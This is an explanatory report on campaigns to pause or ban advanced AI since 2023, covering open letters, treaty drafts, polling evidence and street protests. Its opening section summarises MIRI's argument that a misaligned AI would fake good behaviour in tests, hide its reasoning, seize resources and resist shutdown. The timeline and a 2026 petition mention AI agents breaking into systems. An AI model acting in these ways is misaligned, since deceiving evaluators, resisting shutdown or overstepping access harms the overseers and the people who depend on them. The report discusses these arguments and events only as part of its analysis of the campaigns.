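# What campaigns to halt advanced AI have achieved since 2023: public opinion, activism and policy

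## What halt advocates ask for and how their influence can be measured

Halt advocates campaign to pause, stop or prohibit the development of the most advanced AI. They want more than regulation, which would set rules for AI companies while their work continues. The campaign became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the largest models (the pause letter). In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (the extinction statement). Since then halt advocates have collected signatures, marched, published a book, lobbied legislators and drafted treaties. Their achievements are hard to identify, partly because they ask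 for different things and partly because AI itself has made so much news over the same years.

Most of the argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Legislators and pollsters define the word in their own ways, which affects what a bill would cover and what a poll shows.

### The high-doom view

The high-doom view is the belief that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would very probably cause human extinction. Its best-known proponent is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit whose research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments act aggressively and soon. MIRI's *The Problem* sets out the reasoning. AI progress will not stop at the human level, because computers run faster than brains and are easier to expand. Any system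 that can finish long, complicated tasks must pursue its goals tenaciously and work around obstacles. Developers cannot reliably choose those goals, because training shapes a system's outward behavior but gives them little control over what it ends up aiming at. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have both the motive and the ability to take resources that humans need and to prevent anyone from switching it off.

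MIRI argues that more thorough testing by companies would not show whether an advanced system is safe. A capable system with bad goals would behave well until it had a chance to take over, so safe and dangerous systems would both produce good laboratory results. Penalizing signs of dangerous thinking during training could simply hide those signs. The decisive test would come with a system smarter than its makers, and nobody can run that test safely because a failure could leave nobody to try again. MIRI also argues that it would not help much for one careful company to stop, because less careful ones would continue. It therefore wants a worldwide ban. As a first step, it wants governments to build an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware and confining advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, so that they could shut that work down.

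The case for a halt depends heavily on the claim that developers cannot learn what they need to know about stronger systems by studying weaker ones. People who expect dangerous abilities to arrive gradually, with failures small enough to recover from, have more reason to favor testing over a halt.

### Pauses, prohibitions, bans and treaties

The pause letter made the mildest of the main demands. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments would impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, did not sign. He wrote in TIME on 29 March 2023 that the pause was better than no moratorium but that the letter was "asking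 for too little to solve" the problem.

A conditional prohibition lasts until its conditions are met. The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which the Future of Life Institute also organized, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. It names no one to judge when either condition is met. PauseAI, an international protest group that dates from 2023, makes a similar demand despite its name. PauseAI (2024) proposes stopping the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The group says training should never resume if that turns out to be impossible.

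Stop AI, a civil-disobedience group that targets companies in San Francisco, wants a permanent ban from the outset. It argues that nobody should build a smarter-than-human system because no experiment could show that it will stay safe forever. The group proposes that governments destroy existing general-purpose models at or above the level of GPT-4. It also wants governments to eventually limit the training of any neural network to 10¹² floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer), which would rule out practically all modern AI.

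An international treaty could enforce any of these demands across borders. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an early draft, which would impose a global moratorium by limiting computing power. In the most detailed version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from MIRI's governance team propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, trained with roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have exceeded the limit. Because better algorithms can make up for less computing power, the agreement would also restrict some research. Inspectors would monitor any site with more computing power than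 16 H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues accept that the halt could last decades and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty that would let development continue until government AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable, at which point a pause would begin. This puts the burden of proof on those who see danger, rather than on those who want to build, as MIRI would prefer. The treaty also relies on testing to identify unacceptable risk, which MIRI thinks testing cannot do.

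Some campaigners start by asking companies for a pledge. The novelist Robin Sloan joined a San Francisco march by the group Stop the AI Race because its demand was concrete. The group wants the head of every major lab to publicly commit to pausing if every other major lab credibly does the same. Such a pledge would be easier to win than a treaty, but no lab would have to pause until every major lab had made it.

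### Supporters who put the risk lower

Many people who sign or march do not hold the high-doom view. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter and heard from 37. Most did not share the letter's apocalyptic scenario, and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. They wanted developers to slow down, regulators to act and the public to pay attention. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed despite having "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is too small and self-selected to estimate the share of all signatories who thought this way, but it does show that a signature is poor evidence of what the signer believes.

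Campaigners call a person's estimate of the chance of disaster from AI their "p(doom)". PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* implies about 40% for the group's founder, Joep Meindertsma, and invites readers to join however high their number is. Scher and colleagues cite 20% from Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, and 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. These figures are all well below 90%, though they are not strictly comparable, because people mean different things by disaster and often give no time limit. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10% would justify a halt, since governments strictly control far smaller risks, such as those from nuclear power. They also expect some people to back a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or misuse.

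The London protests show how mixed the coalition has become. PauseAI organized a march on 28 February 2026 with Pull the Plug, a British group that focuses on existing harms. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, which is a different request from a pause. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported a September protest outside Downing Street based on an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage among its reasons for another march that December, and did not mention extinction.

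All this makes it hard to isolate the effect of blunt talk about near-certain extinction. A minister who changes position after such a march might be responding to the warning of extinction, the complaint about copyright, or the sight of both groups marching together.

### Main events, March 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement |
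| November 2023 | First AI Safety Summit, United Kingdom |
| September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares |
| 22 October 2025 | Superintelligence Statement |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug march, London |
| July 2026 | Break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, US Congress |
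| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI rally |
| 5 December 2026 | March Against the Machines, London |

### Four levels of effect

A campaign can affect attention, opinion, salience and policy, but success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. The pause letter drew enormous coverage, but Silicon Valley did not heed it, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) noted.

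Attention means that people notice the campaign or its subject. News coverage, web searches and questions in parliament are reasonable evidence of it. Signature totals and crowd sizes are weaker evidence because they often come from the organizers and do not always agree. For the February march in London, PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 people, while a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) described marching with thousands. A PauseAI rally on 21 November drew around 1,000 people, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. That is roughly triple PauseAI's figure for February, but a decline if the volunteer's account is right.

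Opinion here means the answers people give pollsters about AI. Good evidence of change would come from asking comparable samples the same question before and after a campaign. The best samples come from a probability panel, whose members the polling firm recruits by random selection. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, and the firm weights their answers to resemble the population. Random selection lets the firm calculate a margin of error, the range within which chance alone could move a result. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people asked. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people split evenly, the margin is about 3 percentage points. The margin on the difference between two such polls is more than 4 points, so an apparent rise from 50% to 53% may be due to chance. Opt-in polls often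 report a margin too, but it depends on the assumption that weighting has made the volunteers representative.

Question wording can affect a poll's result more than sampling error does, and the margin of error doesn't account for it. Stop AI cites 2023 polls by the AI Policy Institute, a US think tank, in which 72% of Americans wanted AI development to slow down and 63% wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. The group concludes that a majority already wants AI development to stop, though neither question was about stopping it. The Center for AI Safety reported a poll, released with the Superintelligence Statement, in which about two in three US adults opposed creating superintelligence at least until it is proven safe and controllable. Both people who never want it built and people who would accept it after a few years of successful tests could give that answer.

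Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. A person can favor a ban when asked and not think about AI again, including when voting. A large majority for a pause is weak evidence of salience, because the pollster raised the subject. Better evidence comes from open questions, such as what the country's most important problem is, and from surveys that make people choose between issues. Rising concern about "AI" can also mislead if people are thinking of jobs or electricity bills.

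Policy covers laws, treaties, government bodies and binding commitments by companies. A law that restricts development is strong evidence that policy has changed. A bill is much weaker evidence, since a single legislator can introduce one with no prospect of passing. Campaigners are also quick to credit protest for policy changes. In its proposal, Stop AI says that Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, pressured Parliament into issuing no new oil and gas licenses, and treats this as proof that roadblocks work. But Britain also changed its governing party in the general election of July 2024, and the proposal does not separate the effect of the protests from that of the change in government.

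### Working out what caused a change

Suppose a poll in April 2023 had found more concern about AI than one a year earlier. Either the pause letter, which had just appeared, or new AI products could have caused the increase. ChatGPT had been released between the two polls, and OpenAI had launched GPT-4 in the same month as the letter. Using these products might have made people worried, and the products might also explain why so many people signed the letter.

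The influence of campaigns became harder to separate from that of events in 2026, as accidents and warnings from inside the industry multiplied. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), an August petition for a temporary pause, opens with an AI system hacking a company and then says that people building AI have themselves asked for a slowdown. Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, from September, expresses horror at a warning from Anthropic researchers the same day. Yet both petitions ask for things that halt advocates had been demanding for years. Events may have caused the alarm while the campaign supplied the demands, in which case neither would explain the petitions alone. Company insiders may also have spoken up partly because earlier campaigns had made it respectable.

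Four tests can narrow the possibilities. The simplest is timing, because a change that began before a campaign cannot be its result. Even this test requires careful dating. The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, but Yudkowsky, writing on 29 March, described it as published that day. The Future of Life Institute's website dates the Superintelligence Statement 22 September 2025, a month before Semafor reported it. Using the website's date, a poll taken in early October would be wrongly counted as taken after the statement's release.

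A second test is to compare places or periods that the campaign reached with those it did not. If concern rose as much in countries where hardly anyone had heard of a letter, the letter probably had little effect. But few places are unaffected, because news of both the campaigns and the products crosses borders quickly. Knowing what companies would have done otherwise is even harder. Peter Reiner, a signatory whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought the pause letter had slowed companies down but called it "impossible to know whether they would've rushed even faster" without it.

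Random assignment is the best way to separate a message's effect from other causes. In a framing experiment, researchers randomly give people different messages, perhaps one about extinction and one about jobs, and compare their answers afterwards. If the answers differ by more than chance would produce, the messages must have caused the difference. Such an experiment can also show whether a message backfires by reducing support for the policy it was meant to promote. But these experiments usually measure the effect of one short text on people paid to read it. That effect may fade within days and may not resemble the effect of years of argument in the news.

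The most useful evidence of influence on policy is often a document that cites the campaign, such as a bill that quotes an open letter or a minister's speech that mentions a march. This report calls such a documented trace "uptake". It proves that the campaign reached the people writing the policy, but they may have already made up their minds and cited the campaign for support. Campaigners may also persuade a legislator in private and leave no documented trace.

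## The two open letters of 2023

The pause letter and the extinction statement came out two months apart, and Yoshua Bengio signed both. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the pause letter, which made a specific demand of AI companies, but they did sign the extinction statement, which made no specific demands. Politicians soon quoted the statement, but it is difficult to find a policy they adopted because of it.

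### The pause letter

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every major developer. Existing products could stay on the market, and most AI research could continue. The institute also asked for changes that would outlast the six-month pause, including new regulators, independent audits, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, and legal liability for harm. It cited human cloning and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, as evidence that societies can hold back a technology. OpenAI had written that leading developers might at some point need to limit the growth of the computing power behind new models, and the institute replied that this point had come.

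The threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", had no definition. OpenAI had disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor the computing power used to train it, so outsiders could not have told whether a new training run exceeded the threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), published two days after the letter, suggested total computation as a proxy for power but gave no number. It also described the pause as covering models "larger" than GPT-4, which is a different test because a better-trained small model can outperform a larger one. A handful of companies pausing voluntarily might have agreed on a working definition, but a government moratorium, the letter's fallback, would have needed one in law.

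Early signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. The Decoder, a technology news site, initially counted 1,125 names, including three DeepMind researchers but nobody from OpenAI. The text reached social media before its planned release, and some people maliciously added the names of others who had not signed, so the institute tightened its checks. The total passed 30,000 within six months but has barely grown since, and the institute's website now lists 31,810.

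Most Americans polled in April 2023 supported a pause on some AI development. On 7–11 April YouGov, a polling firm that uses an opt-in panel, randomly gave 1,000 US adult citizens one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% when the question mentioned no arguments, 61% when it described the letter and its warning of "profound risks", and 60% when it added the critics' reply. Only about 330 people saw each version, so chance could produce a gap of about 7 points between two of them. Hearing about the letter may have had no effect on support, or a modest one that the poll was too small to detect. The research group Rethink Priorities (2023) found 51% support that April with wording that gave both sides. It also estimated that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, so support for a pause probably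 did not mean that people considered AI a pressing issue.

### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter understated the danger. In his TIME article of 29 March he wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large computer clusters, track every AI chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as training methods improved.

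The passage on enforcement got the most attention. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that they should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Critics accused him of advocating violence, and some thought he had proposed nuclear strikes. He replied on 30 March that all law ultimately rests on force, and that lawful force differs from what people ordinarily call violence. A day later he denied proposing the first use of nuclear weapons and said he had meant that governments should bomb the data center even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that attacking a non-signatory would be extraordinary, though he noted that Israel had bombed an unfinished Iraqi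 reactor in 1981. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

People already worried about AI disagreed about Yudkowsky's article. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of them gather, one commenter accepted that the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99%. But the commenter put it below 20% and called the plan "absolutely insane", because bombing Chinese data centers could start a nuclear war. Others replied that countries would try diplomacy and sanctions first, and that a small country facing a united coalition would probably give way. They disagreed about how dangerous AI is and, separately, about how likely enforcement was to end in war.

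People also argued early on about whether the article would backfire. One participant feared that safety advocates would lose the trust of people who shared some of their concerns but still wanted to use AI. Another sent the article to four friends outside the field. One concluded that it made sense to slow development drastically. A second favored safeguards but found the article overwrought. Four friends are too few to prove much, but the second reaction suggests that a reader can dislike the message and still move toward the policy. A poll that asked only about the article would not show this.

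The article came up at a White House press briefing within a day of publication. On 30 March, Fox News reporter Peter Doocy asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about Yudkowsky's prediction, and she pointed to the administration's existing work on AI risks. The exchange is evidence that the article drew attention, but it did not commit the administration to anything new.

### What companies did during the six months

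No major developer announced a pause. In May, Google said at its developer conference that it was training Gemini, a model intended to compete with GPT-4. In July, Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, announced his AI company, xAI.

OpenAI is the more ambiguous case. On 16 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. If so, OpenAI was doing roughly what the letter had asked, at least for its next major model. But Altman disagreed with the letter's approach and thought that requiring models to pass tests mattered more than a fixed delay. OpenAI had also waited more than six months between training GPT-4 and releasing it, so a gap before the next large run was normal for the company. The letter had also demanded that a pause be verifiable, but OpenAI gave outsiders no way to check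 its claim.

The campaigners gave mixed verdicts when the six months ran out. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) credited the letter with starting a global conversation and listed later developments, including congressional hearings, White House meetings and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. The list does not establish that the letter caused any of these, and the European Commission had already proposed the AI law in 2021. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that companies admitted the possible need for a pause but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" they would slow down. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another signatory, saw "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", and noted that no new laws had passed.

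Russell was more positive, though he was judging governments' attention to AI while Marcus was judging policy. He had once compared humanity's response to AI to an out-of-office reply to an email from aliens announcing their arrival. After the letter, he wrote, governments had at last returned to the office and read the email. Six months later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the letter had made headlines around the world, a well-supported claim that is also about attention.

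### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety released its statement on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence, the signatories called for the world to treat reducing the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", on a level with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was short enough for Meyer (2023) to quote in full in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*.

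The statement was deliberately short because Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, wanted to unite experts who disagreed about how AI might cause a catastrophe and what to do about it. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message. Hendrycks also believed that many people in the industry were worried but would say so only in private, and he called the statement a "coming-out" for some of them. A short introduction above the sentence said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, expressed the hope of making the subject respectable to discuss, which the statement could do without changing any law.

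The center first approached a few prominent scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month so that he could speak more freely about AI's dangers. The statement then made its way to the major companies, where some employees signed. By the day of release it had more than 350 signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center verified each one by email or personal contact, which avoided the false names that had embarrassed the pause letter's organizers. The signatories included:

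- Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Hinton and Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks
- Ilya Sutskever, one of the scientists behind OpenAI's GPT models
- executives from Microsoft and Google, and professors at Chinese universities
- Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia

Meta's leaders did not sign. Nor had Yann LeCun, who led its AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

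The signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei made it difficult to dismiss extinction as a worry held only by outsiders who did not understand the technology. None of the three had signed the pause letter, and they probably would not have signed this statement if it had demanded a stop to training. Because it made no demands, chief executives could sign it and still approve new training runs.

### How governments responded

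The pause letter drew the earliest responses. On 30 March 2023 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, cited it when urging governments to carry out an agreement on AI ethics that they had adopted in 2021. The Future of Life Institute's FAQ page presented this as evidence of momentum, but UNESCO was using the letter to promote an existing agreement that contained no pause. On 17 April twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI law answered with a letter of their own. They disagreed with some of the pause letter's more alarming claims but shared its concern about the speed of development, and they asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to call a summit on advanced AI. This is stronger evidence of influence, because the legislators were responding directly to the letter and asked for something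 new, although they did not endorse the pause.

The White House and the Senate had both taken up the subject before the extinction statement appeared. Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met AI company leaders on 4 May, and Altman testified to the Senate subcommittee on 16 May, asking for regulation that included government licenses for the most powerful models. The hearing did not convey the idea of extinction clearly. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind. By the time Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July, senators had a much plainer version of the claim from the statement. Congress passed no law restricting advanced AI that year.

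On 24 May, six days before the statement was published, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. The official account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Responding to the statement, Sunak acknowledged that people would be concerned by reports comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and said the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to YouGov (2023). On 7 June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park that November. The statement may have strengthened the case for a summit or made it easier to announce. But the government was already discussing existential risk before the statement was published, and the three executives had been able to make their case to Sunak in person.

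Von der Leyen gave the statement its most prominent official reading when she quoted it in full in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 13 September. She called for an international panel of experts on AI, modeled on the one for climate change, and for quick agreement on the AI law. She also offered European start-ups the use of the EU's supercomputers to train their models. The speech could have satisfied both people who wanted AI development to stop and people who wanted Europe to catch up, because the statement takes no position on which is right.

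On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, which promised outside testing before release and ways of marking AI-generated content. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations but let them continue training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Future of Life Institute had proposed audits, watermarks and tracking of computing power in March 2023, but other researchers and officials had proposed them too, and the order cites neither open letter.

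### The ten-point rise in Britain

A British poll may not offer better evidence that the statement changed minds, although it first appears to. YouGov has asked Britons several times since 2016 which causes they think most likely to make humans extinct, letting them choose up to three from a list. In 2016, 5% chose robots or artificial intelligence, compared with 7% in January 2022 (YouGov, 2022) and 17% in 2023. The last survey ran from 31 May to 1 June 2023 (Field, 2023, *Likelihood of various human extinction events*), starting the day after the Center for AI Safety released the statement.

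The increase is too large to be a fluke of sampling. The firm questioned 1,747 adults in the first of those two surveys and 2,076 in the second, so if both had been simple random samples the margin on the difference would be about 2 points. Nor had Britons simply become more anxious about everything. YouGov also asked whether the government should prepare contingency plans for each threat:

| Threat | January 2022 | 31 May–1 June 2023 |
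|---|---|---|
| Robots or artificial intelligence | 43% | 64% |
| Nuclear war | 79% | 88% |
| Asteroids | 57% | 62% |
| Volcanoes and tsunamis | 61% | 64% |
| Pandemics | 84% | 87% |
| Climate change | 81% | 82% |

Support for planning rose for every threat in the table, but by far the most for AI. Most of the rise for nuclear war came in early 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Something specific to AI had therefore changed, but the statement was only the most recent possible cause. YouGov's previous survey was about fifteen months old. In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article had appeared, Hinton had left Google and Altman had testified to the Senate. Without a survey from mid-May, the statement could account for anything from none to nearly all of the ten points. Attitudes had also begun to change much earlier. YouGov's report on the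 2022 results noted that only 27% of Britons had wanted contingency plans for AI in 2016, so support had already risen by 16 points before ChatGPT existed.

Answers to this question change quickly with the news. The share choosing nuclear war rose from 43% in the January 2022 survey to 61% within weeks, which YouGov linked to the invasion of Ukraine. A warning from the heads of the AI companies was in the headlines as the interviews began, and could plausibly have had a similar but smaller effect. *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a British government survey carried out later in 2023, also found that people widely recognized existential risks from AI. According to its report, this probably reflected how visible the idea had become in the preceding months. That is a reasonable guess, but the survey could not separate the effects of different sources of that visibility.

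The effect of a fresh headline on public opinion might also fade. Rethink Priorities (2024) found that 9% of Britons named AI as a likely cause of extinction when they had to think of causes themselves. The 17% figure came from a question that listed causes, and people nearly always choose an item more often when they see it on a list. The difference therefore does not show a fall, but it does suggest that 17% overstates how many people had the danger in mind.

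YouGov described AI as a "top threat to human survival", which might suggest a broader change in opinion than had occurred by June 2023. Far more people still chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) or pandemics (29%) than AI. More people had come to see AI as a possible cause of human extinction, but the share who expected an extinction event in their lifetime had not risen. When asked separately what first came to mind about AI, 17% of Britons mentioned its apocalyptic potential and 52% mentioned everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society.

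### Criticisms and replies

The first reference in the pause letter is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The four publicly rejected the letter within days of its release. They argued that talk of powerful future minds fed the industry's hype and drew attention away from the harm companies were already doing to workers, artists and minorities. Bender repeated the charge when the extinction statement appeared. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that she wrote that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use, bias and pollution of the information ecosystem.

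The organizations behind both letters denied that people had to choose between addressing present and future harms. The Future of Life Institute called the two "not mutually exclusive" and listed its own work on present harms, including support for the EU's AI law and for US action against misleading claims about AI. Hendrycks said it was crucial to address the harm that people were already suffering, and added that few people had worried about pandemics before COVID-19 either. These replies show what the organizations intended, but they do not settle Bender's charge, which is about what audiences and legislators would do with limited attention. Later survey experiments, however, have found little sign that extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms.

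Another common suspicion was that the companies were serving their own interests. An executive who warns that a product might end the world also implies that it is very powerful, and a strict licensing system could keep out smaller rivals. The suspicion is reasonable in the case of Altman, who supported licensing and ran the company best placed to obtain a license. It does not explain why Hinton gave up his job at Google, or why hundreds of academics signed. Meta's absence also counts against a simple commercial explanation, since Meta was promoting itself as an AI leader too. With the pause letter, people suspected instead that competitors wanted OpenAI to stop while they caught up, and Musk's new company made this look more plausible.

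The Future of Life Institute answered in its FAQ that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, but admitted that the safety measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". These answers imply that the pause was too short to achieve much of its purpose. The institute argued that even a brief stop would relieve the competitive pressure on companies and help build the political will for slower reforms. Yudkowsky responded to the same problem by calling for a moratorium with no end date.

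Other critics complained that the extinction statement had no practical content. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that it identified no particular dangers, remedies or people responsible for acting. Hendrycks had left these out to get the signatures, and he succeeded. John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to start drawing up rules. But the statement gave governments no way to hold its signatories to any particular rule. A week before signing it, Altman had said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI law. He withdrew the threat within days, but the statement would not have stopped him from repeating it.

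## Street protest: PauseAI, StopAI and the marches of 2026

Advocates of a halt began protesting in the street within two months of the pause letter. Their London protests grew from two people in 2023 to several hundred, perhaps 1,000, in November 2026. PauseAI, the largest of the protest groups, stays within the law and lobbies politicians. Former PauseAI members founded Stop AI, which has blocked office entrances and accepted arrest.

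### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma was running a Dutch software firm when ChatGPT came out. A talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made him worry about AI, and in spring 2023 he put his job on hold and started a group on the messaging app Discord. On 23 May five members stood outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, one with a placard reading "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable". Volpicelli (2023), in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, reported that the Discord group had about 140 members. Meindertsma said most of them worked in tech or had a background in AI safety.

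The five protesters in Brussels wanted governments to hold a summit on AI risk and to pause development until they were ready for it, according to PauseAI (2023). Britain announced a summit two weeks later, but more powerful people had already been pressing for one, so the protest probably made no difference.

PauseAI then timed its protests to the summits. PauseAI's *About Us* lists a protest at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and coordinated protests in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit of May 2024. It also lists chapters in countries including Canada, Kenya, India and Serbia. Active membership is much smaller than that spread suggests. An undated progress list from PauseAI counts more than 2,000 people on Discord and more than 100 volunteers. PauseAI US, led by the evolutionary biologist Holly Elmore, is a separate organization that protests and lobbies Congress.

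The British chapter of PauseAI has the best claim to have changed something. In August 2025 it published an open letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Google had not let the government's AI Security Institute test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the chapter's own review, points out that Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months after the letter. The letter's timing and subject are consistent with it having influenced Google, but Google may have planned to provide access anyway. Testing a model before release is also far short of pausing its development.

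### Stop AI and the hunger strikes

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 after leaving PauseAI. They wanted to engage in illegal civil disobedience, which PauseAI forbids. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). Stop AI also wants a permanent ban rather than a pause.

Stop AI focused on OpenAI. Its members blocked the entrance to the company's San Francisco offices, and police arrested several of them. In November 2025 someone working on the group's legal defense served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater, which made national news. The following month Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

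Reichstadter had also begun a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 2 September 2025. Within days the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi and another activist, Denys Sheremet, started their own outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Trazzi asked DeepMind for the conditional pledge to pause that became the main demand of the Stop the AI Race marches in 2026. He stopped after about a week for medical reasons, while Reichstadter went on for several weeks. The companies did not give in, but the strikes got press coverage with only three people and almost no money.

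Stop AI soon had an internal dispute, during which Kirchner allegedly assaulted one of its leaders and reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared. The group says it removed both founders in 2025. Five people now lead it jointly and say they are committed to nonviolence.

### Protest sizes, 2023 to 2026

London has the longest series of crowd figures. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), PauseAI UK director Joseph Miller says that only he and the organizer turned up to the first British protest, outside DeepMind's office. Until about mid-2025 the chapter had never drawn 50 people. PauseAI and Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* both put the joint march with Pull the Plug in February 2026 at just over 300. An Extinction Rebellion volunteer remembered thousands, but was probably wrong unless the agency was repeating the organizers' number.

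Turnout in San Francisco has varied more. On Saturday 11 July 2026, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter 2026, *Photos*). On Thursday 17 September, only about two dozen gathered outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference (Torrez 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*), probably because the rally was on a weekday morning. Public alarm had risen sharply since July. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned on 8 September with a warning that AI could soon kill everyone, and Anthropic's chief executive had just endorsed slowing the race (Barmann 2026, *Tuesday Morning Topline*). Another protest took place outside OpenAI in October, as part of a nationwide day of action for a freeze on rapid AI development (KQED 2026, *‘Freeze AI Now’*).

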